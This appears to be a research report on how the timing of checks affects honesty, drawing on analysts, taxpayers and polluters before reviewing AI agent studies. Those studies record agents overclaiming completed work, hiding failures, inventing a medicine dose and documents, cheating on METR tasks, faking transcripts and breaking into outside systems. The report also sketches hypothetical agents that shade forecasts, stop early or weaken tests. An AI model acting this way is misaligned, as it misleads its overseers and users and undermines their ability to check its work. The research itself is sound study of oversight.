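This is unusually direct evidence of an honesty gap. If an analyst forecasts earnings of $1.00 and tells clients that the company will beat that forecast, the analyst's best estimate must be above $1.00. Clients can read both statements, so they aren't necessarily deceived, but anyone who sees only the forecast gets a number the analyst considers too low.

### Whether better analysts revise early or late

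Accuracy can also improve near the announcement because different analysts revise at different times. Kim, Lobo and Song (2011), in *Analyst Characteristics, Timing of Forecast Revisions, and Analyst Forecasting Ability*, examined 242,701 revisions of quarterly forecasts from 1990 to 2009. Analysts who revised later in the quarter tended to have more experience, to have a better record in the previous quarter, to work for larger brokerages and to follow fewer companies.

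Analysts who forecast late have an unfair advantage, since they know more and can see what others have forecast. Kim and colleagues therefore used the relative forecast error, which is the error of the revised forecast minus the error of the consensus on the day before. Suppose earnings turn out to be $1.00. An analyst who revises to $1.06 when the consensus is $1.10 has a relative error of 6 − 10 = −4 cents. One who revises to $1.02 a month later, when the consensus is $1.03, has a relative error of 2 − 3 = −1 cent. The first forecast improved more on the consensus, even though the second was closer to actual earnings.

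The traits associated with late revision were also associated with lower relative errors, which suggests that abler analysts do revise later. But these traits don't explain all of the improvement over the quarter. *Analyst Characteristics and the Timing of Forecast Revision* (Kim and Song, 2009), an earlier version of the research, found that later revisions still had lower relative errors after adjusting for them.

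Annual forecasts seem to show the opposite. In the weeks before a quarterly announcement, when analysts are looking for new information, earlier forecasts improve accuracy more than later ones, differ more from other analysts' forecasts, and move the share price more. The same is true just after an announcement, when analysts are interpreting the results. This suggests that the better analysts forecast first and the others follow them.

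The two findings use different measures of timing. Kim and colleagues count the days since the last announcement, so a forecast made 40 trading days after one announcement and about 20 before the next is late. The other approach restarts the count when analysts turn from interpreting old results to looking for new information, so the same forecast may be early. The findings also concern different forecasts. Analysts revise annual forecasts more often, so the date of any single revision matters less.

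Theory allows for both patterns. Kim and colleagues describe a model by Guttman (2010) in which analysts with better information at the start forecast early, while those who learn faster wait. In another, by Chen (2007), analysts with a good reputation wait because they have little to gain from taking a risk. Only the annual pattern fits Smirnov and Starkov's prediction that earlier forecasts can be more reliable.

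None of these measures shows whether analysts reported what they believed. An able analyst who makes a late, accurate revision may have been gathering information until then, or may have had it earlier and held it back.

### Why analysts are slow to correct their own errors

Analysts usually correct their next forecast too little after a company's results prove them wrong. In a draft titled *The Rational Modeling Hypothesis to Explain Analyst Underreaction to Earnings News*, Berger and Kaplan (2014) found that an analyst whose last forecast was too low was likely to be too low again the next quarter, and likewise for forecasts that were too high. Analysts underreacted more around earnings announcements than at other times. So a check that exposes an error doesn't ensure that the next report fully corrects it.

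Poor judgment doesn't fit as an explanation for the best analysts' underreaction. All-Stars made smaller errors overall than other analysts but underreacted even more to their last error. Analysts also responded well to changes in how long earnings surprises tended to last, which suggests that they understood the pattern but underestimated its size.

Berger and Kaplan think investors may not mind. In surveys from 1998 to 2003, investors never ranked earnings estimates higher than fifth among the qualities they valued in analysts. In 2002 and 2003 they ranked them twelfth out of 15. Investors cared more about industry knowledge and written reports.

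An analyst's forecast also has to match the written report and the financial model behind it. After an earnings surprise, the analyst could improve the forecast immediately by adding the usual share of the error. But without knowing what caused the surprise, the analyst would have to change other numbers in the model arbitrarily to match, and might have to explain those changes to clients. An AI agent that keeps its forecast consistent with an outdated plan could fall behind the evidence in the same way.

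Analysts may even gain from errors in a consistent direction. Berger and Kaplan cite an argument that investors prefer a forecast error with the same sign as the last revision. Suppose an analyst forecasts earnings of $1.00, then receives good news that justifies $1.08, and earnings turn out to be $1.07. If the analyst raised the forecast only to $1.04, the revision was in the right direction and earnings beat the forecast by 3 cents. If the analyst raised it to $1.08, the error is only 1 cent, but the revision looks excessive. An analyst who wants to avoid that impression will raise the forecast by less than the news justifies.

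The draft doesn't establish that investors reward this, and All-Star status shows at most that they tolerate it. Either way, analysts can be more accurate on average and still make predictable errors, so an overseer who ranks agents only by the size of their errors may miss a consistent delay in reporting bad news.

### What carries over to an agent reporting on its own work

An AI agent has no shares to sell or job to look for, so it would need some other reason to walk its forecasts down, such as training or an overseer that rewards it first for a promising start and later for beating expectations. In the migration, the agent might forecast 95 modules on day 2, when its best estimate is 85, to keep the project going. On day 9, when it expects 71, it might forecast 69 so that the final count looks like a success. The honesty gap would go from 10 to −2. An overseer that judged the agent by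 its last forecast would see an error of only two modules.

An agent that follows the more common path in Jensen and colleagues' data would be harder to notice. It could forecast 60, then 65, then 68, and deliver 71, without ever having to report bad news. Predictable upward revisions would expose it over many projects, but an overseer who looked only for falling forecasts would miss them.

The greatest difference is that the agent can change the outcome. In a company, the analyst makes the forecast and the manager influences the result. The agent does both, which creates several possibilities that an analyst doesn't have:

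- It can work harder to meet a high forecast. An ambitious forecast may then be useful even if the agent didn't believe it at first.
- It can stop early after a low forecast. An agent that has promised 69 modules and could finish 71 may leave the last two undone.
- It can interfere with the check, for example by weakening the tests so that more modules count as working.

Company managers can similarly adjust their accounts to reach a forecast, which Richardson and colleagues treat as an alternative to persuading analysts to lower it. For an agent, lowering the forecast, doing more work and weakening the test can all produce the same visible result, a final count that meets expectations.

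This makes the report error a worse measure of honesty for an agent than for an analyst. Suppose on day 6 the agent expects 78 modules and reports 88. The overseer is pleased and gives it extra computing time, which raises the final count to 88. The report error is zero, although the honesty gap on day 6 was 10 modules. A private estimate from that day would show the gap.

These studies cover only forecasts, so they also can't show whether claims about finished work become more honest when the overseer is about to check them.

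Nobody in these studies changed the date of the check while keeping everything else the same. As the announcement approaches, analysts learn more and the company's wishes change. Forecasts that one analyst issues on the same day allow a fairer comparison, because the analyst has the same information for all of them. These forecasts tend to be slightly too low for the nearest quarter and increasingly too high for later ones. But later quarters are also harder to predict, and companies have less immediate need for beatable forecasts of them, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how far away the check is.

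## What happens when the timing of checks is changed for people

Few experiments have changed only the date of a check. The two that come closest concern income tax, and in both, people were more honest when they had to wait longer for news of an audit.

### Waiting for a tax audit

Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*, paid 52 students in Italy €20 each for solving crossword puzzles, then asked for €6 of it in tax. Each student put a payment in an envelope and handed it to an experimenter, who threw a die to decide whether to open it, with a one in six chance of an audit. Anyone caught underpaying owed the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount. For 25 students, the experimenter threw the die immediately. The other 27 had to come back three weeks later for the throw.

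In the first group, 28 percent of students paid in full, compared with 59 percent in the group that had to wait. Among those who underpaid, the median payment was zero in the first group and €4 in the second. Because the groups were small, the true difference in full-payment rates could plausibly be between about 6 and 57 percentage points.

Discounting predicts the opposite result, because the students kept any unpaid tax immediately and could lose it only later. But the predicted effect was small. Paying nothing saved €6 but carried a one-in-six chance of an €18 bill, so the average gain was €3. At the discount rate of 1.3 percent a day given earlier for people, a three-week wait raises that gain by about 64 cents, and any opposing motive worth more than that would outweigh the increase.

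Muehlbacher and colleagues suggest that students paid the tax out of dread, because cheating would have meant three weeks of worry. They did not measure dread, though, and they note that announcing an exact date may have made the audit more prominent in the students' minds.

Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016), in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, used a much shorter wait. In a session of about half an hour, 126 students in Vienna filed 22 tax returns, each with a stated audit chance of about 15 percent. In half of the conditions, students learned of any audit after each return, and in the others only after the last one. Students who had to wait paid 69 percent of the tax they owed, compared with 51 percent for those told after each return.

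This second experiment does not test discounting. The students' pay came from one return, drawn at random at the end, so the gain from cheating arrived at the same time as any fine.

### Dread or missing news

In the second result, the difference grew during the session because students who received immediate news paid less and less. At the start, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is evidence against dread as the explanation, since dread should have produced a difference from the first return.

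Kogler and colleagues therefore favour the explanation that people tend to give a rare event too much weight when they have only read about it, and too little when they learn its frequency from experience. The experimenters placed the audits in rounds 3, 12 and 21 for everyone. Students who were told immediately whether they had been audited twice went through eight rounds in a row without an audit, while the others knew only the stated 15 percent chance. Afterwards, the students who had waited for the news rated the chance of detection at 4.2 on a nine-point scale, compared with 3.2 among those told immediately.

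That can't explain the Italian result, because each student made only one decision and had no earlier rounds to learn from. Dread fits that experiment better, but the evidence for it comes from one small sample. The two results may well have different causes.

Explanations based on dread are hard to apply to an AI agent. A language model computes nothing between calls, so it does not spend a three-week gap between its report and the check waiting. It might still write as if it dreaded an audit, because people write that way in its training text. But the mere mention of an audit could trigger this, regardless of when the audit would happen.

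Learning from experience carries over more easily to AI agents. An agent whose history contains eight unchecked reports in a row has some evidence that checks are rarer than its instructions state. Training goes further by adjusting the model according to the checks that actually took place. If learning from experience is what matters, an overseer could inspect the work early and hold back the result. The students in Vienna had no way to tell the timing of the inspection apart from the timing of the news. The drawback is that the agent could not use the result to fix its mistakes.

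Holding back news may also reduce trust. The students who waited rated the tax authorities as less fair (4.7 compared with 6.4) and were more accepting of tax cheating in general. Kogler and colleagues warn that the students' honesty might not have lasted beyond the first late announcement.

### Just after an audit

In many experiments with repeated tax returns, people pay less just after an audit, which researchers call the bomb-crater effect. This effect does not explain the Vienna result, because the two groups still paid 69 and 53 percent when the rounds that followed audits were excluded.

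Kasper and Rablen (2023), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, rewarded participants for accurately estimating the chance of an audit. Participants' estimates fell after an audit, even though the experimenters reminded them in every round that the chance was fixed. In effect, people who had just been checked believed the next check was further away.

However, the drop in payments depended on how the audits were set up. When participants didn't know the audit rate, and so could learn something about it from being audited, the drop was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When the experimenters audited whoever reported the least, payments rose after an audit.

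Part of the drop is also a statistical artefact, because people who already pay everything can't pay more after an audit and those who pay nothing can't pay less after a round without one. Excluding these cases turned the estimated drop into a rise, even in the basic version of the experiment. Most studies of real taxpayers also find that compliance rises after an audit or stays the same. An overseer therefore has little reason to expect an AI agent to become less honest just after a check, especially if poor reports make the next check more likely.

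### Pollution on days without a monitor

Taxpayers have to guess when the next audit will come, but American cities know when some of their air monitors will run. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses monitors to decide whether counties meet its limits on particles in the air. Many run only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily monitoring. The agency publishes the dates before the year begins.

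In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to measure air pollution on both monitored and unmonitored days. The air near 1,193 sites monitored one day in six was 1.6 percent more polluted on the other five days. The difference was absent at sites with daily monitors and disappeared where a monitor closed for good. Where monitors ran one day in three, the difference was less than 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

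Pollution stayed about level on unmonitored days, with no visible decline as the next monitored day approached, and dropped only on the monitored day itself. None of the four channels fits this exactly, because no later check ever covers an unmonitored day. The closest is interruption, with a zero chance of a check. An agent that knew its overseer read only Friday's log would be in the same position.

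The response was larger when more was at stake. The difference exceeded 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month was above the annual limit, and it was close to zero after a period of clean air. This fits the earlier prediction that dishonesty grows when a decisive threshold is within reach, although Zou measured conduct rather than reports.

Local governments seem to have taken part. On monitored days, they were 10 percent more likely to issue public warnings asking residents to drive less and save energy. These efforts did clean the air for the day. After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the dates when it would have run and hardly changed on other dates. The monitors had given accurate readings of unrepresentative days. Similarly, an agent could have only the modules it expects an overseer to open in perfect order.

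People can also avoid a scheduled measurement by switching off the monitor. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An AI agent that can edit its own log has a similar option.

### Predictions just before the result

A nearer date can also change what people believe. In *Bracing for the Worst*, Taylor and Shepperd (1998) told students about an invented medical deficiency, with either severe or mild consequences, that supposedly affected 20 percent of them. Some students expected to take a test for it. They first thought the results would take three to four weeks, but at the end of the session they learned that the results would come in a few moments.

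Students who expected a test for the severe version estimated their own risk at above 20 percent, and they raised their estimates further when the results were about to arrive. Students who expected no test did not change their estimates, and neither group had learned anything new about their health in the meantime.

Exam predictions change in a similar way. *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006), a review of this research, describes students who predicted their score four times. Their predictions were too high a month before the exam and too low as the professor handed back the papers. The students may have taken their nervousness as a sign that they had done badly, or lowered their hopes to avoid disappointment.

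Carroll and colleagues think that people usually believe these lower predictions. A student whose best guess is 78 may think any score from 70 to 83 is possible and predict a lower score in that range as the result approaches. The exception is someone who predicts failure aloud to avoid "jinxing" the result.

If they are right, the change was mostly in the students' best estimate, not in the honesty gap. The findings therefore support none of the four channels. They also show a weakness in the test proposed earlier, in which a researcher gives two copies of an agent different dates for the check. If news of an early check makes one copy more pessimistic, its lower forecast may be no more honest than the other's. The researcher would need to get a private estimate from each copy after telling it the date.

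Bracing for bad news probably doesn't explain why analysts' last forecasts are slightly too low, because people presumably also braced for bad news before the 1990s, when those forecasts did not yet fall below earnings.

### Lies that the next card can expose

The best evidence on deniability comes from an experiment that varies how well a check can expose a lie but always runs the check immediately. Tergiman and Villeval had 162 people play 27 rounds of a game, half as project managers and half as investors. In each round, the manager sees three cards, each with a 50 percent chance of showing a star, and announces a number of stars. The investor decides whether to invest, and the computer then draws one of the three cards at random and shows it to both players.

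The manager earns 230 tokens if the investor invests and 30 otherwise, whatever the card shows. The investor earns 100 tokens by not investing, and investing brings 300 if the card has a star and 30 if it is blank.

A blank card proves that an announcement of three stars was false. No single card can contradict an announcement of two, because a hand with two stars also contains a blank. In one version of the game, managers met a randomly chosen investor each round. In the other, they kept the same investor throughout. The table shows how often managers who lied at least once told each kind of lie when they had the cards for it:

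| Lie | Chance that the card exposes it | Random partners | Same partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcing three stars with none | 100% | 27.9% | 1.4% |
| Announcing three stars with one | 67% | 30.7% | 2.5% |
| Announcing three stars with two | 33% | 41.5% | 16.7% |
| Announcing one or two stars with fewer | 0% | 52.1% | 46.7% |

A lasting relationship almost eliminated the lies that were easy to expose. It had no discernible effect on deniable lies, since the small difference in the last row could be due to chance. The effects differed because investors punished exposed lies. With a fixed partner, they invested in only 16 percent of rounds after a card exposed a lie, compared with 63 percent after a blank card that exposed nothing, even though both cards were equally bad news about the investment.

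The totals suggest that honesty replaced many of the detectable lies, although Tergiman and Villeval describe the change as a switch from detectable lies to deniable ones. Among all managers who saw one star, the share who announced three fell from 26 percent with random partners to 2.5 percent with fixed ones. The share who told the truth rose from 28 to 50 percent, while the share who announced two barely changed, from 44 to 46 percent. But with fixed partners, deniable lies rose from 36 percent of opportunities in the first nine rounds to 55 percent in the last nine.

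Investors could have identified the managers who lied most by counting how often each one announced two stars. A manager who announces two stars whenever there are fewer than three would do so in about 24 of the 27 rounds, compared with about 10 for an honest manager. Yet an implausible record of announcements had little measurable effect on investors' decisions.

The experiment strongly supports the idea that people lie more when they can deny having lied. It doesn't show that a delay makes lies easier to deny, because the card always came straight after the announcement.

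### Problems hidden until testing

The evidence for repair is weaker, because none of these studies varied how much time people had to fix a problem before a check. The fieldwork by Ford and Sterman described earlier does show the motive. It also shows that honesty can create extra work, since design engineers at an electronics company put off reporting faults to avoid the paperwork that came with every change.

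The real chip project behind their simulation was 73 percent complete at its planned end in week 39 and took until week 69 to finish. To reproduce this, they assumed that teams hid half of the known faults. When they assumed that teams hid all of them, reported progress fell for about ten weeks as testing exposed the faults. The faults remaining at the end amounted to 6.8 percent of the project's scope, compared with less than 1 percent without concealment, because tests against a specification can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong.

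Hidden faults also did more damage when teams worked in parallel, because other teams had built more on the faulty work by the time testing began. Overlapping the project's stages by 50 percent more saved almost 30 weeks if nobody hid anything, but only 11 weeks if everyone did. AI agents that build on one another's modules could run into the same problem.

These numbers show how much harm a late discovery can do, but not whether an earlier test would have made the engineers more honest, because the simulation takes the rate of concealment as given. The paperwork at the electronics company suggests an easier remedy than moving the test, which is to reduce the work that admitting a fault creates for the person who found it, so that they have less reason to wait.

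## How accurate AI agents' progress reports are

Researchers can follow an AI agent's work more closely than an engineer's or an analyst's, because software can record every command the agent runs. Several groups have compared such records with agents' reports. They didn't vary when the work would be checked, but their results show how often the reports are wrong, in which direction, and whether the agent had reason to know they were wrong.

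### Reports at each stage of a task

Wang and colleagues come closest to a profile of report error over the course of a task. They used τ²-bench, a test in which an agent helps a simulated customer with problems such as a slow mobile connection. They added an instruction that every message to the customer must end with a tag for the current stage:

- still gathering information
- ready to act, with nothing changed yet
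- something changed, but the task is unfinished
- finished.

The researchers found the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and reading its state. The state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag until the state changed.

Of the eleven models that attempted all the telecom tasks, four left out the tag at least 90 percent of the time. The table shows how often, in percent, the other seven named the correct stage. The middle columns cover the first and last fifth of the time the task was under way.

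| Model | Before acting | Under way, first fifth | Under way, last fifth | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91 | 12 | 5 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 22 | 7 | 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79 | 31 | 5 | 84 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96 | 56 | 58 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 | 49 | 47 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 67 | 78 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 100 | 48 |

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 usually reported their progress correctly at the start and end, but were nearly always wrong in between. They were less accurate late in the middle period than early in it, and their accuracy recovered only when the correct answer changed to "finished".

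A model that never used the tag for unfinished work would produce the same pattern even if its honesty never changed. The errors partly fit this explanation. In the five models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags named a stage that comes before the agent acts, and the rest claimed too early that the task was finished. Most errors therefore understated the agent's progress. An agent trying to impress its overseer would overstate its progress, as the models in *EmbodiedMonitor* increasingly did on household tasks.

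Some newer models, unlike older ones, are least accurate at the end of a task. GPT-6 Astra was always right while the task was under way but recognised only 48 percent of finished tasks. Claude Opus 5, which completed a slightly smaller set of tasks under the same conditions, scored 95 percent mid-task and 64 percent at the end. Whenever either model chose the wrong tag at the end, it chose one for an earlier stage.

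Part of the disagreement may be about what "finished" means. GPT-6 Astra never used the tag in 42 cases where the problem was solved but the customer had not yet confirmed it, or in 18 cases where it had correctly handed the customer over to a human. An agent could sincerely regard such tasks as unfinished, so these results show errors in its reports but not an honesty gap. The tag instructions don't mention a check, so they give no indication of how near verification is.

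### When the report is missing

An agent can also fail to report at all. To separate missing reports from false ones, Wang and colleagues wrote StageIF, a set of 12 scripted scenarios. Each scenario stops at several fixed points, where the model has to continue. The researchers wrote the conversation up to each point, so they knew the correct report in advance.

On average, seven models gave a correct report 11 percent of the time after the first step of the task and 68 percent of the time once it was finished. In most failures, the model gave no report, either leaving out the tag or using its next tool when it should have reported. In one of the two tag formats, models reported a false stage 13.6 percent of the time after the first step and less than 2 percent of the time at any other stage.

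Six of the models had a clear gap between unfinished and finished tasks. Giving them the correct stage closed at most a sixth of that gap, so missing information about the stage explains little of it. Models were much better at marking only their final message, which they did 99 percent of the time.

Scoring software can also miss a correct report because of its format. GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in a data format that the standard scoring program rejected, so it scored zero at every stage even though its mid-task tags were all correct. The table above ignores this wrapper for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

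A missing report has no honesty gap, because the agent hasn't claimed anything, but it can still disrupt the work. In a trial where the software used the tags to decide when to stop, 22.7 percent of runs ended because a tag was missing, and only 1.6 percent ended because the agent claimed to be finished before it was.

When the researchers removed the tool needed for an unfinished step and assigned that step to another system, false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent across nine models. The task was equally unfinished in both versions, but a model with no work left to do might have meant that its own share was complete.

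### Claims to have read everything

A stage tag leaves little room for exaggeration, but a claim that a review is complete leaves more. Smyth and colleagues tested such claims with OverclaimBench, a benchmark that asks agents to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say how they scoped the review. All the files fit within the amount of text each model can process at once, so every review was feasible.

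Twelve models attempted each of five reviews 20 times, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the reviews. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of the 1,140 runs. Another model then compared the agent's report with the list of unopened files and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review.

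| Model | Opened every file (% of runs) | Admitted the gap (% of incomplete runs) | Left it out (% of incomplete runs) | Claimed a complete review (% of incomplete runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 41 | 0 | 59 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 25 | 2 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 17 | 19 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 5 | 37 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 10 | 56 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 4 | 40 | 56 |
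| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 24 | 66 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |
| Four open-weight models | 39 | 25 | 14 | 61 |

Overall, 80 percent of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading. Grok 4.6 left most gaps unmentioned, so counting only explicit false claims would make it look like the most honest model by far.

These results come closer to showing an honesty gap than the wrong stage tags do. The agent's own record listed the files it had opened, so it had the information it needed to report accurately. But nobody asked the agents privately what they believed, and an agent can lose track of what it has read in a long session.

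An agent can also repeat another agent's error. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs and six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that each take on part of the work. Requiring subagents made agents more likely to open every file, but 83 to 100 percent of the reviews that remained incomplete did not disclose the gap. The main agent may have believed what its subagents told it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a published document about the model's testing, that the model sometimes passes on subagents' claims without verifying them.

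The size of the gap made little difference. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Under the earlier model's penalty, *kg*², agents would make large false claims less readily than small ones. But an agent that says it reviewed every file makes the same claim whether it missed one file or fifty, so its decision may be closer to all-or-nothing.

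The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were hard to spot. An overseer who rated agents only on the defects they found would give the lowest ratings to the agents that honestly admitted a gap.

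Rates of overclaiming in everyday use are probably different. The researchers made the reviews large and spread the evidence across files because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made it look worse than other models. The prompts were neutral, and the researchers did not vary how near a check was.

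Developers have since replaced several of these models and also test for the behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems the company found in coding traffic. OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, but 94 percent of the later GPT-5.6 models' reports on incomplete reviews were misleading.

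### Failures that agents hide

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 200 tasks they could not complete as asked. The researchers disabled tools, supplied irrelevant files or asked for documents that did not exist. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, all since replaced, and had GPT-5 judge whether each final answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | Average share of runs that hid it |
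|---|---|
| The agent cannot open the file | 63% |
| The file does not contain the answer | 76% |
| The agent cannot open the file, but a similar one is nearby | 54% |
| The agent has no tool to download the file | 72% |
| The file does not exist online | 61% |

In the third row, the agent answered from the similar file without saying so. When the requested document did not exist, agents also created a fake version in 45 percent of runs and presented it as real. GPT-5 never did this, probably because OpenAI had trained it against deception, but it hid the problem in 63 percent of the runs where it could not open a file.

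Guo and colleagues call this behaviour deception, but their formal definition covers any report that makes a failed run look successful, including honest mistakes. In some cases, the logs give stronger evidence of dishonesty. One agent searched for the dose of a medicine, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This run was one of ten that the researchers selected as illustrations, so it doesn't show how common such clear cases are.

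The form of the request strongly affected how often agents hid failures. In three models, removing the requirement to answer in a set format, such as multiple choice, reduced the share of hidden failures from 88–95 percent to 48–73 percent. A strict format may leave an agent nowhere to admit a problem. Explicitly telling agents not to guess and to report problems reduced the share from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent.

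Agents may also be more likely to hide a failure when they have more work to do. When the researchers removed the task that followed a failed download, the share of failures agents hid fell from 90 to 70 percent in one model, from 90 to 76 percent in another, and hardly at all in the third. They did not vary how soon anyone would check the answer.

### Fourteen linked tasks under one supervisor

In the studies so far, agents handled short conversations or single assignments. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a consultant who completes 14 linked tasks for a startup, from estimating its market to planning its launch. One AI agent plays the consultant and another plays a supervisor, who comments on each attempt and allows up to three per task. Random events add pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrives within two weeks.

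After the run, an AI auditor reads the whole history and marks each interaction as deceptive or not. Across 20 runs per model, the average share of deceptive interactions ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. OpenAI's o3 scored 41 percent and GPT-4o 64 percent. Newer models have replaced all of these.

The auditor judged deception from the agents' messages without a private estimate to compare them with, so its verdicts are weaker evidence of an honesty gap than a contradiction between a report and a log. Some cases are still fairly clear. In one, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its documents in a particular way. The agent eventually said that it had "internalized" the requirement, but it was still citing them incorrectly.

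A supervisor and an auditor check each report in this simulation. The supervisor responds immediately, but mostly sees what the agent has chosen to submit. The auditor reads everything after the last task, so a report on task 1 is 13 tasks further from the audit than a report on task 14. Each task is always the same distance from the audit, and the rates given above are averages across all tasks. A breakdown by task could show whether deception changes as the audit approaches, but any change could also arise because later tasks depend on more earlier work, including any fabrications in it.

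Xu and colleagues varied how much the auditor could see. With access to the history, it found 7.1 percent more deceptive cases than when it judged only the step right after each event. Some of the additional cases were omissions or false statements several turns after the event. This comparison measures how well an auditor detects deception, not how an agent would respond to a later audit.

The supervisor trusted the more deceptive models less, which looks like the effect of reputation described earlier. But poor work could explain both the deception and the distrust, since an agent with weak analysis has more to hide and gives its supervisor more reason to doubt it.

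### Coding agents in ordinary use

Records of real work avoid the artificial obstacles, but error rates are harder to calculate from them. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58 percent of episodes of misaligned behaviour. This figure is not the share of all reports that were inaccurate. If, for example, 5 percent of sessions contained one misaligned episode each, about 1 percent of sessions would contain an inaccurate report.

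The 395 disputed claims that Yang and colleagues collected have a similar limit, because they leave out any false claim that nobody noticed.

The time users take to verify an agent's work surely varies in ordinary use, because some run the code immediately and others rely on it for months before checking it. But a transcript often ends before the user checks anything. This could make late checks look harmless, because users have had less time to discover the false reports they check last. A useful record would give the date of every later check, including those that found nothing wrong.

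### Cheating on long tasks

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, has found that cheating can make results on long tasks almost impossible to interpret. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. For example, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

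| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, so cheating must have been very common on those tasks. This does not give the cheating rate for each task length. Smyth and colleagues cite another METR report from 2026, which found that cheating was concentrated on the hardest tasks.

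An agent can cheat without misreporting, for example by exploiting a bug and telling its overseer. It can also do poor work within the rules and lie about it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol concealing misbehaviour as well, but the time horizons concern only cheating and don't show how accurate the model's reports were. METR also did not vary when checks took place.

Agents that cheat can also falsify the transcripts that researchers use to check their reports. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. If a false report matched a faked transcript, comparing the two would not reveal that the report was false.

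### Why long tasks, hard tasks and late checks are easy to confuse

Long tasks are usually harder, and an overseer who waits for the finished result also checks them later. A higher rate of false reports on long tasks could therefore come from their length, their difficulty or the later check.

Suppose an agent hides half of its failures no matter when the check comes. It fails 20 percent of two-day tasks and 70 percent of ten-day tasks, and the overseer checks each task at the end. The agent then falsely reports success on 10 percent of the short tasks and 35 percent of the long ones. This difference comes entirely from the higher failure rate on long tasks, so it isn't evidence that a later check makes the agent less honest.

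Comparing only failed runs removes the effect of differences in success rate, which can change how models rank. In OverclaimBench, Claude Sonnet 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 48 percent of all runs, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 39 percent. Among incomplete reviews, the rate was higher for Fable 5, at 74 percent compared with 64 percent for Sonnet 5. Fable 5 made fewer false claims overall because it completed more reviews.

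A longer task also gives an agent more opportunities to report falsely. If each report has an independent 2 percent chance of being false, the chance of at least one false report is about 10 percent in a task with 5 reports and 64 percent in a task with 50. Researchers should therefore measure the rate of false reports per report as well as per task. A long history can also make honest mistakes more likely, because the agent has more to keep track of.

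Xu and colleagues note that GPT-4o deceived in 29 percent of cases on an earlier benchmark of isolated situations and in 64 percent of interactions in their long simulation. They attribute the difference to sustained pressure over many tasks. But the two tests also differ in their tasks and scoring, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length, and it is even weaker evidence about the effect of the timing of the check.

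## Whether AI agents' reports respond to the prospect of checking

An AI agent has no career to protect, so a future check can influence its reports only if something else connects the result to the agent's behaviour. This connection could be the agent's memory during the task, the records people keep between tasks, the reward used to train it, or the developer's choice of which model to keep. The conditions that make a distant check less influential are different for each.

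### Substitutes for a career

During a task, the agent's memory is the text it can still read, such as its instructions, its own reports and the overseer's replies. Suppose a session lasts ten days. If a check on day 5 exposes a false report, the agent works under a suspicious overseer for the remaining five days. If the check comes on day 9, the suspicion lasts only a day. A check on day 12 comes after the session has ended, so its result never reaches the agent that wrote the report.

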